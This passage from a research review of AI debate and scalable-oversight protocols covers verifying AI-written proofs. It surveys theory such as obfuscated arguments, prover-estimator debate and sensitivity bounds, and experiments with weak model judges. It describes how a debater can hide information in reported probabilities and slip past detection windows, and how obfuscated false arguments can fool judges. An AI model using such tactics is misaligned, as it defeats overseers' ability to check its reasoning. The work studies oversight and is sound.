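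The first two conditions imply that a false claim passes a round with probability at most r = 1 − c(1 − q). The person keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 1/r after every pass, and rejects the claim at the first failure. If the score reaches 20, the person accepts the claim. The risk of accepting a false claim is then at most 5%, because the score for a false claim behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes everything each time at fair odds or worse. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20.

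With q = 0.5 and no human error, five passes are enough, since 2⁵ = 32. If the person gets one check in ten wrong, r rises to 0.55, and five passes give a score of 19.9, just short of 20, so a sixth is needed. The effect on true claims is worse, because each round is another chance for a mistake to get a true claim rejected. Over six rounds, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is only 0.9⁶, or 53%, even if the reasoner always answers well. With one wrong check in a hundred, five rounds are enough and the guaranteed chance is 95%.

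All of this requires q to hold for every false claim after every possible history, but the rounds don't have to be independent. The blind spot violates the condition on q because a flaw the verifier can't see passes with probability 1.

Zhang and colleagues leave the source of a trustworthy q to each application, and their examples rely on randomness. To test whether two large matrices A and B multiply to C, one can pick a random vector x of zeros and ones and compare A(Bx) with Cx. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, whatever the mistake, so q = 0.5. In another example, an organizer checks a conference schedule against one of J requirements drawn at random, which gives q = 1 − 1/J. With 100 requirements, the organizer needs 299 random draws to bring the risk of missing a violation below 5%, so checking all 100 would be better.

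Several small checks can still be more reliable than one big check if the big one is hard to do without mistakes. In the matrix example, five random checks limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort limits it to 6.2%. But these figures depend on how difficult each task is assumed to be. Halving the assumed difficulty of the direct multiplication lowers its limit to 3.4%.

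The verifier may also follow up on anything suspicious, provided it still makes some random checks. If it uses the matrix test in a randomly chosen half of the rounds, q is 0.75, and it needs eleven passes to bring the chance of missing an error below 5%. The follow-up questions may catch many errors in practice, but they don't strengthen the guarantee.

No one knows q for a language model that reads a proof and comments on it. Zhang and colleagues would accept a model as the checker only if someone could bound its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the reasoner uses. A good average score on a benchmark does not provide that bound. Their guarantee also covers only one fixed argument, so if the reasoner can revise its proof, each version would need its own review.

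### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes described false arguments that the honest side cannot refute even though it knows they are false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate them with her example, a dispute over whether a large number is prime.

Some fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding a factor. The simplest uses Fermat's theorem that if x is an odd prime, then 2^(x−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by x. For x = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal the factors 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea and also detects composite numbers that pass the simpler test.

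Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. Any factorization would need a factor below 10, so she splits her claim in two, saying that there is no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. Bob has to point to the false statement, which he can do at once. But if Alice makes the same claim about the product of two random 300-digit primes, Bob would have to factor it, and the RSA cryptosystem is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to do that. Alice can keep splitting her ranges for as long as Bob keeps challenging them. Both can run the Miller–Rabin test and be confident that one of the ranges contains a factor, but neither can say which. If Bob guesses, the debate will almost certainly end on a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will think Alice was right.

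The prime-counting debate of 2018 has the same structure, and it works only because its debaters have unlimited computing power.

A judge can't solve this problem by distrusting every argument in which nobody finds a flaw, because that would mean distrusting correct arguments too. The problem also arises outside number theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments, and think training could well drift towards it in some settings.

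The primality example is easy to resolve by letting Bob show the judge the Miller–Rabin test. For the same reason, a verifier of AI-written proofs should be allowed to reject a proof by giving a counterexample to the theorem, even if it can't say which step is wrong. The hard cases are those in which the honest side has no such short argument of its own.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the first answer to obfuscation in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. In its simplest form, Alice writes out her entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge one at a time. Bob either accepts the argument or names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. If there is an error, Bob can always find it by going through the steps in order, since each is easy to judge. But Alice could not use this method to show that a 600-digit number is prime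 by ruling out factors, because she could never finish writing down every trial division.

"Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. For an argument of T steps, an honest debater does work roughly proportional to T log T and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

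The protocol covers only claims that a very patient person could check by reading a complete written argument, and Alice has to write all of it. For a mathematical proof, filling in the small steps that the author skipped is much of the work of formalizing it. Once someone has done that, Lean can check the proof, and there is little left to debate.

People also don't always give the same verdict on the same step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a version that allows for this. Alice states the probability that a person would accept each step, and if Bob disputes one of these probabilities, the judge tests it by asking about that step many times. The number of judgements grows with K², where K measures how much the final outcome can change relative to the largest change in any single probability. The protocol saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

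A proof is a bad case for this version. If the conclusion needs all T steps, and the chance of accepting each step drops by a tiny amount ε, the chance of accepting all of them drops by about Tε. K is then about T, and K² is far more than the T judgements it takes to read everything. (Even with K = 1, the formula in the protocol asks for about 20 million judgements. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small.)

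*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that Alice can also use the allowance for noise to pass on information unrelated to the question. She shifts every probability she reports up by a small amount Δ if some hidden fact is true, and down by Δ if it is false. If Δ is less than 1/(16d), where d is 150K rounded up, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation under debate returns yes. The information in the transcript still grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reveals the hidden fact.

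This effect builds up slowly. With K = 1, the shift must stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after almost six million rounds. Holland and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which lets Bob complain about a persistent bias over the last W rounds. Alice then almost always loses if her shift is at least 1/(d√W). A window of 256 rounds therefore catches shifts of 1/(16d) or more, but it misses smaller ones and gives the judge extra work.

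A reasoner could do something similar in mathematics by choosing between several valid constructions. The theorem would still be true, so this matters mainly to people worried about what else a model is communicating, rather than whether the proof is right.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the short arguments of the original game and relieves Bob of having to locate the error. After Alice has answered the question and Bob has said how likely a yes is, each round runs as follows:

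1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false among them.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she gets the direction right, and loses points if she gets it wrong. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimates as the standard.

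Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true while maintaining that the claim as a whole is false. Alice will probably pick a true sub-claim, so Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she splits that sub-claim into ten in the same way, his next error is about one point. She gains very little, because to gain more she would have to know where Bob is badly wrong. An obfuscated argument therefore loses, whereas it wins in the original game.

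The main assumption is stability. A way of splitting a claim into sub-claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, but Alice needs a stable split to be sure of winning with a true claim. If the only arguments she can find are unstable, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

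Bob's job also takes a lot of computation. The bound on it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10¹⁸ for twenty, so q has to stay small. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to find one, because the proof constructs Bob's estimates by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, which nobody can run. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and it applies when Bob adapts to an Alice whose strategy is already fixed.

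The main theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint. The July 2026 version explains that the preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one sub-claim is, given the answers to others), when it should have limited how much each sub-claim's own probability could change. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found and fixed the error. The acknowledgements also thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

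### Sampling when an argument can tolerate errors

Chen, Li and Xun then joined Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too delicately on them, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise he draws one sub-claim at random, and the debate moves to it. After d levels, a person judges the remaining claim.

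The running example is a claim that holds if most of the published studies support it. Suppose there are 60 studies and Alice says that 40 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 30 support it, so she is wrong about at least 10 of her 40. If Bob picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false statement, even if he has no idea which ones are false. The same bound holds for any number of studies if Alice says that two thirds of them support the claim.

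Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 studies support the claim. A single error would turn her majority into a minority, so Bob would have to check all 50. He can reject this kind of argument as too delicate.

The exact measure is *fractional block sensitivity*. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight, over all sub-claims, that meets this condition. Bob draws a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form one of these sets, so he draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. For 40 studies out of 60, changing the outcome takes at least ten reversals, so a weight of 1/10 on each of the 40 is enough, and ρ is 4. For 50 out of 99, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1,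 so ρ is 50.

The chance of following a lie through all d levels is at least 1/ρ^d, and Bob can repeat the debate until he is confident. Stability in the corrected version of prover-estimator debate is the same quantity, so the two protocols cover the same problems. But the newer guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the opponent does.

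*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no method can do much better if human judgement is a black box, which one can question but not look inside. Any method then needs on the order of ρ^d judgements, even if the checker can see the entire tree of sub-claims and talk to Alice without limit. The result assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle several of them.

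### What this means for a proof

A proof is valid only if every lemma it uses is true. The paper gives the sensitivity of such an all-or-nothing rule as the number of its parts. It doesn't apply this result to written proofs, so what follows is a short inference. Each lemma needs a weight of 1, because reversing any one changes the conclusion. So a proof with q lemmas has sensitivity q, and if one lemma is false, drawing one at random finds it with probability 1/q.

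| Alice's argument | Sensitivity ρ | Least chance of finding a lie, one level | Two levels of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies agree, and she needs a majority | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree, and she needs a majority | 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 20 lemmas, and she needs all of them | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 400 |

If each of the 20 lemmas rests on 20 smaller steps, there are 400 steps at the bottom, and a random path has a 1 in 400 chance of reaching a single bad step. Bob would need about 1,200 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random sampling therefore saves him no work, since he could read all 400 steps with a third of the effort.

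Splitting the proof differently doesn't help. If Alice halves it at each stage, as in the prime-counting game, the sensitivity of each stage is 2, but getting from 400 steps to one takes nine halvings, and the sensitivities multiply to 2⁹ = 512. A second, independent proof of the same theorem doesn't help either, at least in the worst case. If the theorem is false, both proofs must be wrong, but each may have only one false lemma among its 20, so a random draw from all 40 still has a 1 in 20 chance of picking a false one.

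Brown-Cohen and colleagues seem to expect this, since they give mathematical proofs as their example of arguments that depend very precisely on each part. They suggest that future protocols might require Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and keep prover-estimator debate for fuzzier ones.

A verifier that can see where the flaw is can do better than 1 in 400. The lower bound assumes that the verifier can learn whether a bottom-level step is right only by judging it directly, but many mathematical mistakes are easier to find. A reader who noticed the reversed inequality in the proof of Cohen's conjecture 41 would not have needed to sample any steps. Suppose a verifier picks out the right lemma 60% of the time, and then the right step within it 60% of the time. It finds the flaw in 36% of attempts, which is 144 times the rate for random draws. At the opposite extreme are obfuscated arguments,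 in which reading gives no clue to where the flaw is. Where the errors in AI-written proofs fall between these extremes is an empirical question.

*Debate is efficient with your time* illustrates how little a judge needs to read when given a good pointer to an error. Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and Bob gives the address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, the result at that step and the two inputs to it. For a calculation of m steps, the judge reads about log₂ m + 3 bits, which is 12 bits for 400 steps and 23 for a million.

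The same trick works on the judge's own calculation in any other debate, which gives the paper's logarithmic bound on the number of places the judge must look. That bound is close to the minimum. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge needs at least log₂ n looks, and letting the judge choose at random lowers this by at most about three. Proving that some problem in NP needs even log₂ n + 6 looks would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, because it would improve on the best known lower bounds on circuit size.

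These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob needs only nine bits to tell the judge which of 400 steps is flawed, so the judge has almost nothing to read, but in an obfuscated argument Bob has no feasible way to find that step.

### One prover and a black box

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of them truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that one can count on these conditions and ask what a verifier can do with a single untrusted prover. Their setup is the closest in this body of work to one reasoner facing one verifier.

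Shamir's single-prover theorem does not help when the computation consults a black box. Its proof turns the computation into polynomials and tests them at random points, which requires the verifier to have the computation's exact instructions. Nobody has such instructions for human judgement. A result *relativizes* if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same black box. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that a result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

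Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have proved that no single-prover method can relativize for all computations. This is because, when the outcome depends on every answer from the black box being right, the verifier has to check every answer, and the prover saves it no work. Chen and colleagues therefore look for special cases and find two.

In the first, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. The prover in effect holds a list of all the questions to the black box and their answers. The verifier first gets a short checksum of the list, to stop the prover from making up entries to suit the test. It then interacts with the prover to test whether the list leads to the claimed result, which requires seeing only a few entries, and checks those entries by asking the black box the same questions. Against a cheating prover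 with limited computing power, the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε questions, or roughly a hundred to tolerate 1% of wrong answers, however long the computation is. Versions that hold against unlimited provers are less efficient when later questions depend on earlier answers.

In the second case the black box is a polynomial of low degree, and a single question is enough. One can convert a fixed database into this form, but human judgement has no known structure of this kind.

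Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when people are the black box, because people make mistakes. They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. For a proof, this makes each verdict on a step more reliable, but the proof still fails if any one step fails. With T steps, ε has to be smaller than 1/T, so the verifier would have to ask at least about T questions.

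Formal proofs avoid this problem. The PCP theorem, another classic result that fails with a black box, says that one can rewrite a formal proof so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives a real chance of exposing an error. The rewriting spreads any single mistake over many places, so sampling works again. But formal proofs are also the only kind that Lean can check completely, so the verifier hardly needs the shortcut.

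Humans must still judge whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. One wrong definition can be enough to change that meaning, just as one wrong step can be enough to invalidate a proof. If just one of the 218 definitions behind OpenAI's August results were wrong, someone who checked ten at random would have less than a 5% chance of finding it.

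## Experiments in which a critic advises a weaker judge

Theory doesn't settle how often a critic finds the flaw in a false argument in practice, or whether a judge weaker than the critic can tell a good objection from a bad one. Most experiments on these questions share a design. A strong model, the reasoner, answers a question and explains its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the answer and objects to it or, in some versions, agrees with it. A weaker model, the judge, reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is right. The experimenters have an answer key, so they can count the judge's mistakes.

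The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the reasoner argues its case and no critic replies. Zhang and colleagues point out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. Another comparison gives the judge only the answer, with no further argument. This one matters more for checking proofs, because if the judge does no better with a critic than with the proof alone, a user may as well give the proof directly to the judge.

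### How to score a judge

Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of a judge. Suppose the reasoner gets 70 of 100 questions right. A judge that accepts every answer is 70% accurate without checking anything. A more careful judge that accepts 50 of the 70 right answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones is also 70% accurate, but half of the answers it rejects are wrong, compared with 30% of all answers.

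Macro-F1 distinguishes between the two. It is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the labels "right" and "wrong". The F1 score for a label is 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of answers correctly given that label, b is the number incorrectly given it, and c is the number that should have been given it but weren't.

| Judge | F1 for "right" | F1 for "wrong" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
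| Accepts everything | 140/170 = 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Accepts 50 of 70 right answers, rejects 20 of 30 wrong ones | 100/130 = 0.77 | 40/70 = 0.57 | 0.67 |

### The 2024 experiments

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested the design on nine tasks, with 128 two-choice questions from each. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers, and four models of different strengths acted as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes consultancy easy to beat.

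Debate's advantage over a judge answering alone depended on whether the debaters knew something the judge did not. When only the debaters could read the article that a question was about, debate helped every judge except the weakest. When everyone had the same information, as in the tasks on logic, science and grade-school mathematics, debate helped little or not at all. The second result is the relevant one here because the reader of a proof can see all of it.

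Kenton and colleagues also read twelve debates on logic puzzles that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In eleven of them the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, so a correct objection is evidently not enough if the judge can't use it.

In another version, the reasoner chose its own answer. Without an opponent, the judge found wrong choices as convincing as right ones. Adding an opponent helped the judge catch many more of the wrong choices, though it also accepted slightly fewer of the right ones. The opponent still had to object to every choice, and Kenton and colleagues suggested trying one that could agree.

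### Five pairings on code and logic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, did this in May 2026. They used 976 programming problems, which hidden tests mark as solved or not, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Neither set is mathematics. Each debate ran as follows:

1. The reasoner writes an answer.
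2. The critic thinks it over and says whether it agrees, with reasons.
3. Both speak in two further rounds. Neither sees the other's speech from the same round, and neither may change sides.
4. The judge, who has also seen the problem, decides whether the answer is right.

The researchers used the same answers for consultancy and the other comparisons wherever they could, so that differences in the scores would come from what the judge read.

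| Task | Reasoner and critic (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points |
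| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |

The first three gains are clear. The last two are statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than 3 to 5 points.

Most of the gain over consultancy came from rejecting wrong answers. In the three pairings that improved, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong answer fell from 16.0% to 8.7%, from 18.3% to 8.3% and from 27.7% to 18.5%. The share that rejected a right answer hardly changed. In interactive-proof terms, soundness improved with almost no loss of completeness, at least when the reasoner was not trying to deceive.

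The same three pairings also beat a judge that read the answer without a critic, by 14 to 18.5 points when the critic gave only one critique. The critic helped Claude Opus 4.5 in a different way, because a critic corrects whichever bias the judge has, and this judge was too strict. Without a critic, 21% of its verdicts rejected a right answer. One critique reduced that to 0.8%, while acceptances of wrong answers rose slightly, from 16.0% to 19.2%.

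Debate's gain over consultancy depends heavily on how good the judge already is. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge simpler instructions, the gain on code fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using the 122B model as judge instead reduced it to 3.3, and making both changes reduced it to 1.9, which is indistinguishable from zero. Debate's score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, while consultancy's rose from 0.69 to 0.82. So a user who can run the stronger model as judge gets most of the benefit without any debate.

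On code, adding a second consultant that argued independently for its own answer did not measurably help the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse, so extra text does not explain the gain.

### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions, and in their view debate helps only if both hold.

The first condition is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This differs from a condition people often rely on, that checking an answer is easier than finding one. The strong model was better at checking than at solving in all five pairings, including the two that gained nothing. In those two, the critic's macro-F1 was about the same as that of a judge reading the answer alone, so the judge had nothing to learn from it.

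The second condition is that the judge must check the critique instead of repeating it. One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The reasoner's program rejected only totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critique, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic gave the correct minimum, the judge tested that claim on a tree with three nodes. A root with two leaves has subtrees of sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5, so the program was wrong to accept a total of 3.

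The gpt-oss-20B judge does the opposite. The critic correctly pointed out that a program failed for n = 0. The judge replied with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program handles n = 0 as a special case, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge did any checking of its own. Among its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had done so in 82% under consultancy, but only 31% in debate and 16% in debate without rebuttals. The judges that benefited from debate checked in at least 91% of cases with a critic present. No person verified these ratings. There were also only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them, so nobody can tell which one matters. Elasky and colleagues call the pair of conditions a hypothesis.

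Later figures cast some doubt on the second condition. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal rewrote in June 2026, compares the judge's recall when the critic was right with its recall when the critic was wrong. Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that the judge labels correctly.

| Reasoner and critic / judge | Recall when the critic is right | Recall when the critic is wrong |
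|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Qwen3.5-35B, the judge that supposedly checked nearly everything, had the biggest fall. Some fall is expected, because a question the critic gets wrong is probably harder for the judge too. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is likely rubber-stamping, despite instructions to verify the answer for itself. This is consistent with the May experiments, where the judges that gained from debate ended up within 3 points of their critic's own score. The first condition seems to matter most, and a judge that writes out a check may still be following the critic.

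The critic's mistakes therefore matter. In the May experiments, critics endorsed a wrong answer in 7% to 20% of all cases. They objected to a right answer in under 2% of cases on the logic puzzles, but in 3% to 11% on code. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a line that updates a counter, and got the wrong output. When the reasoner pointed to the omitted line, the critic repeated the trace. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false trace through a program is easier to make plausible than a false claim about a puzzle, which the example grids would expose. Long calculations in a proof are probably like code in this respect.

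The first condition, at least, is useful in practice, because one can measure the critic and the judge separately on a small set of answers with known correctness before running any debates. For research proofs, the cost is in having experts grade that set.

### The results on mathematics

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the May paper because trial debates had gone badly. On a problem about handing out candies to 25 students, the reasoner answered 300, which is not the official answer, and the critic called the derivation logically sound. On an inequality about concave sequences, the final number was right, but the solution depended on the claim that the extreme case is a sequence falling by equal steps, and the critic accepted this claim without proof. Grading with an answer key would mark both this solution and a judge that accepted it as correct.

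The June post added mathematics anyway. It pooled three collections of competition problems and scored only the final answers, so the figures below measure how well a judge recognizes correct answers, not valid proofs.

| Reasoner and critic / judge | Problems | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate without rebuttals | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
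| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

(The post's summary counts five pairings that gain and two that do not, out of eight, so the table is the better guide.)

Full debate beats consultancy in all three rows, by 15.5, 6.4 and 3.4 points. Compared with a judge who only reads the answer, a single critique raises the larger Qwen pairing's score by 6.8 points, lowers gpt-oss's by 2.3, and leaves the smaller Qwen pairing's unchanged. Full debate does no better on this comparison, and it lowers the smallest judge's score by 5 points.

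The two comparisons differ because consultancy is worse than no argument. Letting the reasoner defend its answer lowers the judge's score by 7 to 11 points in every row, and Elasky and colleagues found from reading transcripts that this leads the judge to agree with wrong answers. Of the larger Qwen pairing's 15.5-point advantage over consultancy, 10.6 points come from the harm done by consultancy, and only 4.9 are an improvement over reading the answer alone. The easiest lesson to apply when checking mathematics is probably to keep the reasoner's advocacy away from the judge.

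A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 could favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges that often give both verdicts. The objection is reasonable. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts answers at random scores 0.50 if it accepts half of them and 0.40 if it accepts 90%. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect could account for about 1 of the 14 points the larger Qwen pairing gained on code. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, which is 50% for any judge that guesses. By this measure, debate beat consultancy on mathematics by 6.3 points for the larger Qwen pairing and 5.8 for gpt-oss. The smaller Qwen pairing's 2.3-point gain could be due to chance.

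The advantage over consultancy is real, but it looks larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy. Measured by accuracy, the larger Qwen pairing gained 2.5 points on mathematics and gpt-oss gained 5.0.

Errors in the answer key also add noise, and they can hurt debate in particular. In an earlier coding experiment by the same researchers, judges accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong when they had seen a debate, compared with 30% when they had read only the answer. The researchers traced the difference to ambiguous problems and faulty tests. For the June results, they corrected the answer key for one of the three mathematics collections.

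### Whether more rounds help

Removing the rebuttals changed little. In the three pairings that gained on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. With Qwen3-4B as judge, rebuttals turned 104 rejections of programs into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but macro-F1 did not improve. On mathematics, rebuttals raised one pairing's score by 1.9 points and lowered the other two by 1.9 and 5.0. Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, a single critique took about half as many tokens as a full debate.

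A small study by Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on AI oversight, had a different result. The group used best-of-N selection, drawing N answers from a model and keeping the one the judge scored highest. This approximates, without any training, what training does to a model rewarded for winning. For each question the group drew 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This cost about $500 per question, so the group could afford only 28 questions in its main experiment, ten of them coding problems and the rest logic puzzles and Lean proofs.

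On the coding problems, without a critic, selecting answers the judge preferred made them less likely to be right. Adding a critic stopped this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also raised accuracy on the logic puzzles. On the Lean proofs, a critic raised accuracy but a rebuttal then lowered it, even though the reasoner won more often. Letting the reasoner think for longer worked better than debate on these proofs. The judge had to guess whether Lean would accept a piece of code, including whether the lemmas it cites exist in the library. That task is rather different from following a mathematical argument, and Lean can do it directly.

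Both findings can be true because Elasky and colleagues measure how often the judge labels a given answer correctly, while Arcadia Alignment measures whether the highest-scoring answer is right. Suppose a judge has read critiques of 50 answers to one question. It scores the ten right answers 0.8, one wrong answer 0.9 and the other wrong answers 0.2, and it accepts anything above 0.5. It labels 49 of the 50 correctly, but the answer it ranks first is wrong. If rebuttals then raise the right answers to 0.95 and leave the other scores unchanged, the labels stay the same but the top answer is now right.

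The critics also have different instructions. Arcadia Alignment forbids its critic to concede, so it attacks every right answer, which then needs some defence. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic usually agrees with a right answer, which leaves little to rebut.

The judge's strength may also matter. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition-style mathematics and compared debates with and without a rebuttal. In preliminary runs with their normal judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage. It helped once they weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. A weak judge can't fully explain Arcadia Alignment's results, though. The group's main judge seems similarly limited because it answers in a single word, but the group's conclusions held when it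 let that judge reason first on the coding problems.

In all of these experiments, a rebuttal can only defend the original answer. None of them tests a round in which the reasoner repairs its proof, though repairing the proof is the main purpose of multiple rounds between a verifier and a reasoner.

### A counterexample with the wrong arithmetic

Arcadia Alignment also tried selecting the critiques that hurt an answer most. On average, this did not measurably improve accuracy, but it helped on five of the ten coding problems, where the better critiques contained a numerical counterexample.

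One of these problems is really mathematics. A tree has N arms of length M that meet at a centre. A walker starts at the centre and moves to a random neighbouring point at each step, and the task is to find the expected number of steps until the walker has visited every point. The reasoner guessed the formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1) after matching it to a single sample, N = M = 2, for which it gives the correct answer, 20.

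In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases, found that the formula seemed to fit them all, and still insisted that it must be wrong. The judge gave the answer a score of 0.59, meaning it was still more likely right than wrong. In a strong critique, the critic claimed that for N = 2 and M = 1 the true value is 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's score dropped to zero.

The true value is 5. The walker reaches one of the two end points on the first step and returns to the centre on the second. It then has an even chance of choosing the unvisited end, and each wrong choice adds two steps. The walk takes 3 steps with no wrong choices, and there is one wrong choice on average, so the expected total is 3 + 2 = 5. The case in the strong critique does refute the formula, but its value was miscalculated. The weak critique used the same case, with a calculated value of 6 and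 the conclusion that the formula fitted.

The judge reached the right verdict but clearly had not checked the sum. A critic that made a similar miscalculation against a correct formula might well have persuaded it too. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that someone can test, such as a small counterexample, and this case suggests that someone should also test them. A short program would be enough to test a numerical claim.

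### Is it still a debate?

The reader who questioned macro-F1 also objected, more fundamentally, that a critic free to agree is a grading aid rather than a debater. On this view, experiments on overseeing capable models should test the adversarial game, because the danger is a model that argues for something false.

Elasky and colleagues accept the description. They chose the format because it allows a fair comparison with a consultant that is also free to say what it believes. They want to train models on both this game and the zero-sum one. In their planned version, the reasoner and critic compete for reward only when they disagree. If they agree, neither gains anything, and both lose if the answer is wrong. The 2018 game also let both sides give the same answer, but one of them still had to lose.

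How much the objection matters depends on the purpose. A mathematician who wants to know whether a proof is right need not mind that the help comes from a grading aid. But soundness must also hold against a dishonest reasoner, and here the reasoner argued for whatever it believed. A low rate of accepted errors is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform against a reasoner trained to win.

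Some evidence suggests that letting models agree helps the judge when both models are honest. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions, many of them scientific, on which two models disagreed and at least one was right. The models look for the exact point on which they differ, and either may adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, against 49.2% when the models had to keep to their sides, which is no better than chance. The advantage was clearest for judges much weaker than the models they supervised. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the models broadly reason in good faith. If both models settle on the wrong answer, the judge will almost certainly follow them.

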